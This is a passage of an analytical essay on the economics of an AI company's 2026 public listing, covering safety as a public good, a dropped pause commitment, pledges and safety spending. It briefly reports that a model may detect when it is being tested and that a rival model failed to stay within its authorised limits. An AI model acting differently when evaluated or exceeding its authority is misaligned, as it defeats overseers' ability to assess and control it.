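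But the bank pays for its own protection. Suppose a safer model would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 points, and the bank values this at $1,000 for each of its 100,000 employees, or $100 million. It still has little reason to pay for this reduction in risk, which is what economists call a *public good*: the bank would get the same protection if only its competitors bought the safer model.

Customers also can't easily tell how safe a model is. Anthropic concedes in its draft prospectus that a model may detect that it is being tested, which severely limits the company's ability to assess the model's safety. A customer who has used the model for a month knows even less, so protection from catastrophe is a credence good as well as a public good.

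Some safety measures reduce sales. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused to let customers use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic says the refusal cost it revenue. The refusal benefited people who might have been surveilled, but they were not the paying customers.

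### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Until February, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 of the policy, effective 24 February, removed that commitment. The newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports, outside reviews in some cases and a list of safeguards it recommends to the whole industry. The company raised $30 billion that month.

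Anthropic can defend the change by arguing, as it does for staying at the frontier, that a pause by the most careful company would leave less careful ones in the lead. But every company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make this argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower progress. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first proposal regardless of what others did. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with Amodei.

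Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Reuters described as a response to OpenAI's success with GPT-6 Astra. According to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, Anthropic explained that its call for a slower pace concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, which it expected developers to be able to train soon. So the release did not contradict the essay, though it did nothing to slow AI development.

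On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) attributes the decision to poor results in safety evaluations, and Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The decision shows that a company under heavy competition can delay a product without waiting for its rivals. It is weaker evidence of concern for outsiders, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority either, and OpenAI may have acted partly or wholly to protect its sales.

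When Anthropic's prospectus became public in October, Mowshowitz took it to mean that the company would accept evaluators whether or not others did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. On listing day, Amodei sounded less conditional, promising to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. He said neither business nor political pressure would change this.

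The listing-day pledge and the essay may be compatible, because the pledge concerns the safety of Anthropic's systems and the essay concerns the speed of the whole industry. Anthropic could check each of its models patiently and still release them fast enough to make its rivals hurry. Under the pledge, Anthropic also decides when it is confident enough, and outsiders may be unable to check that decision unless the evaluators can report what they find.

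Whether a conditional promise to slow down can work depends on what each company would do if the others kept it. If they all prefer a joint slowdown to anything else, they mainly need a way to check on each other, which embedded evaluators could help with. If each would rather race ahead while the others wait, they are in Ada and Tom's position with their app, and a government would probably have to enforce the agreement. Commercial pressure makes the second situation more likely. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old produced more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, so a company that waited half a year while its rivals released new models could lose many customers.

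### What the money buys

The case for Anthropic's sales depends partly on whether the proceeds reach work that helps humanity. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* points out that Anthropic did not disclose its safety spending in the September draft. Anthropic also called the returns on that spending unclear. It has said that about 6 per cent of its computing for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. It spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that had been for research, 6 per cent would be about $540 million, or roughly 3 per cent of its revenue in those months. This leaves out researchers' salaries, and safety work may need less computing than other research, so safety's share of effort could be higher.

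The charitable pledges are much larger. Anthropic has promised at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the offering price. Its founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The company has also committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects with governments (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). If the fund spends well, it could help many people who have never bought anything from Anthropic. But the fund holds Anthropic stock, so its budget rises and falls with the company's commercial success.

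Revenue also gives Anthropic influence. Governments listen to Amodei partly because his company makes some of the most capable models. A research institute with no product could have written the same essay in September, but Altman and Musk might not have answered it, and the institute would have had nothing to refuse the Pentagon. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's charge that Anthropic has used some of this influence to lobby against strong regulation and has quietly dropped safety commitments. If the critic is right, more revenue for Anthropic could lead to weaker rules.

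The other reading is that revenue keeps Anthropic in the AI race. According to Yeni Şafak, the company has committed since late 2025 to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. Payments to SpaceX's AI subsidiary alone will reach about $3.1 billion a month. In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that sales depend on new models and that staying at the frontier involves continuous, overlapping releases.

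Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to get AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Amodei wants the industry to approach this kind of AI slowly. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still plan to get there first if they don't, but Anthropic's investors have now paid for it to try.

The debts make a pause expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the listing added $79 billion. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate of $450 billion in computing commitments over seven to ten years. Spread evenly, that is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, which the company could pay for about three years with no revenue. It would have other bills, and some contracts end sooner, but customers would still pay for existing models during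 a pause in training. This supports Amodei's claim that the listing puts Anthropic in a stronger position to do the right thing. Losing customers and its place at the frontier would hurt the company more, and it couldn't easily buy either back.

If Anthropic's research and influence cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that is worth $8 trillion to the people now alive, which would far outweigh the downsides of almost any amount of ordinary commercial behaviour. If its part in the AI race raises the risk by the same amount, $75 billion of charity would offset less than 1 per cent of the harm. Nobody has measured either effect, and the company's sales would look the same in both cases.

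Anthropic showed in 2026 that it will give up some revenue on principle when it refused the Pentagon, although agreeing would have been more profitable. It has not yet shown that it will give up its place at the frontier. It dropped its commitment to pause in the same month, and its later calls for restraint mostly depend on other companies. Anthropic would give better evidence if the outside evaluators asked for three more months to test a finished Claude model and it waited, even while OpenAI was selling a better one.
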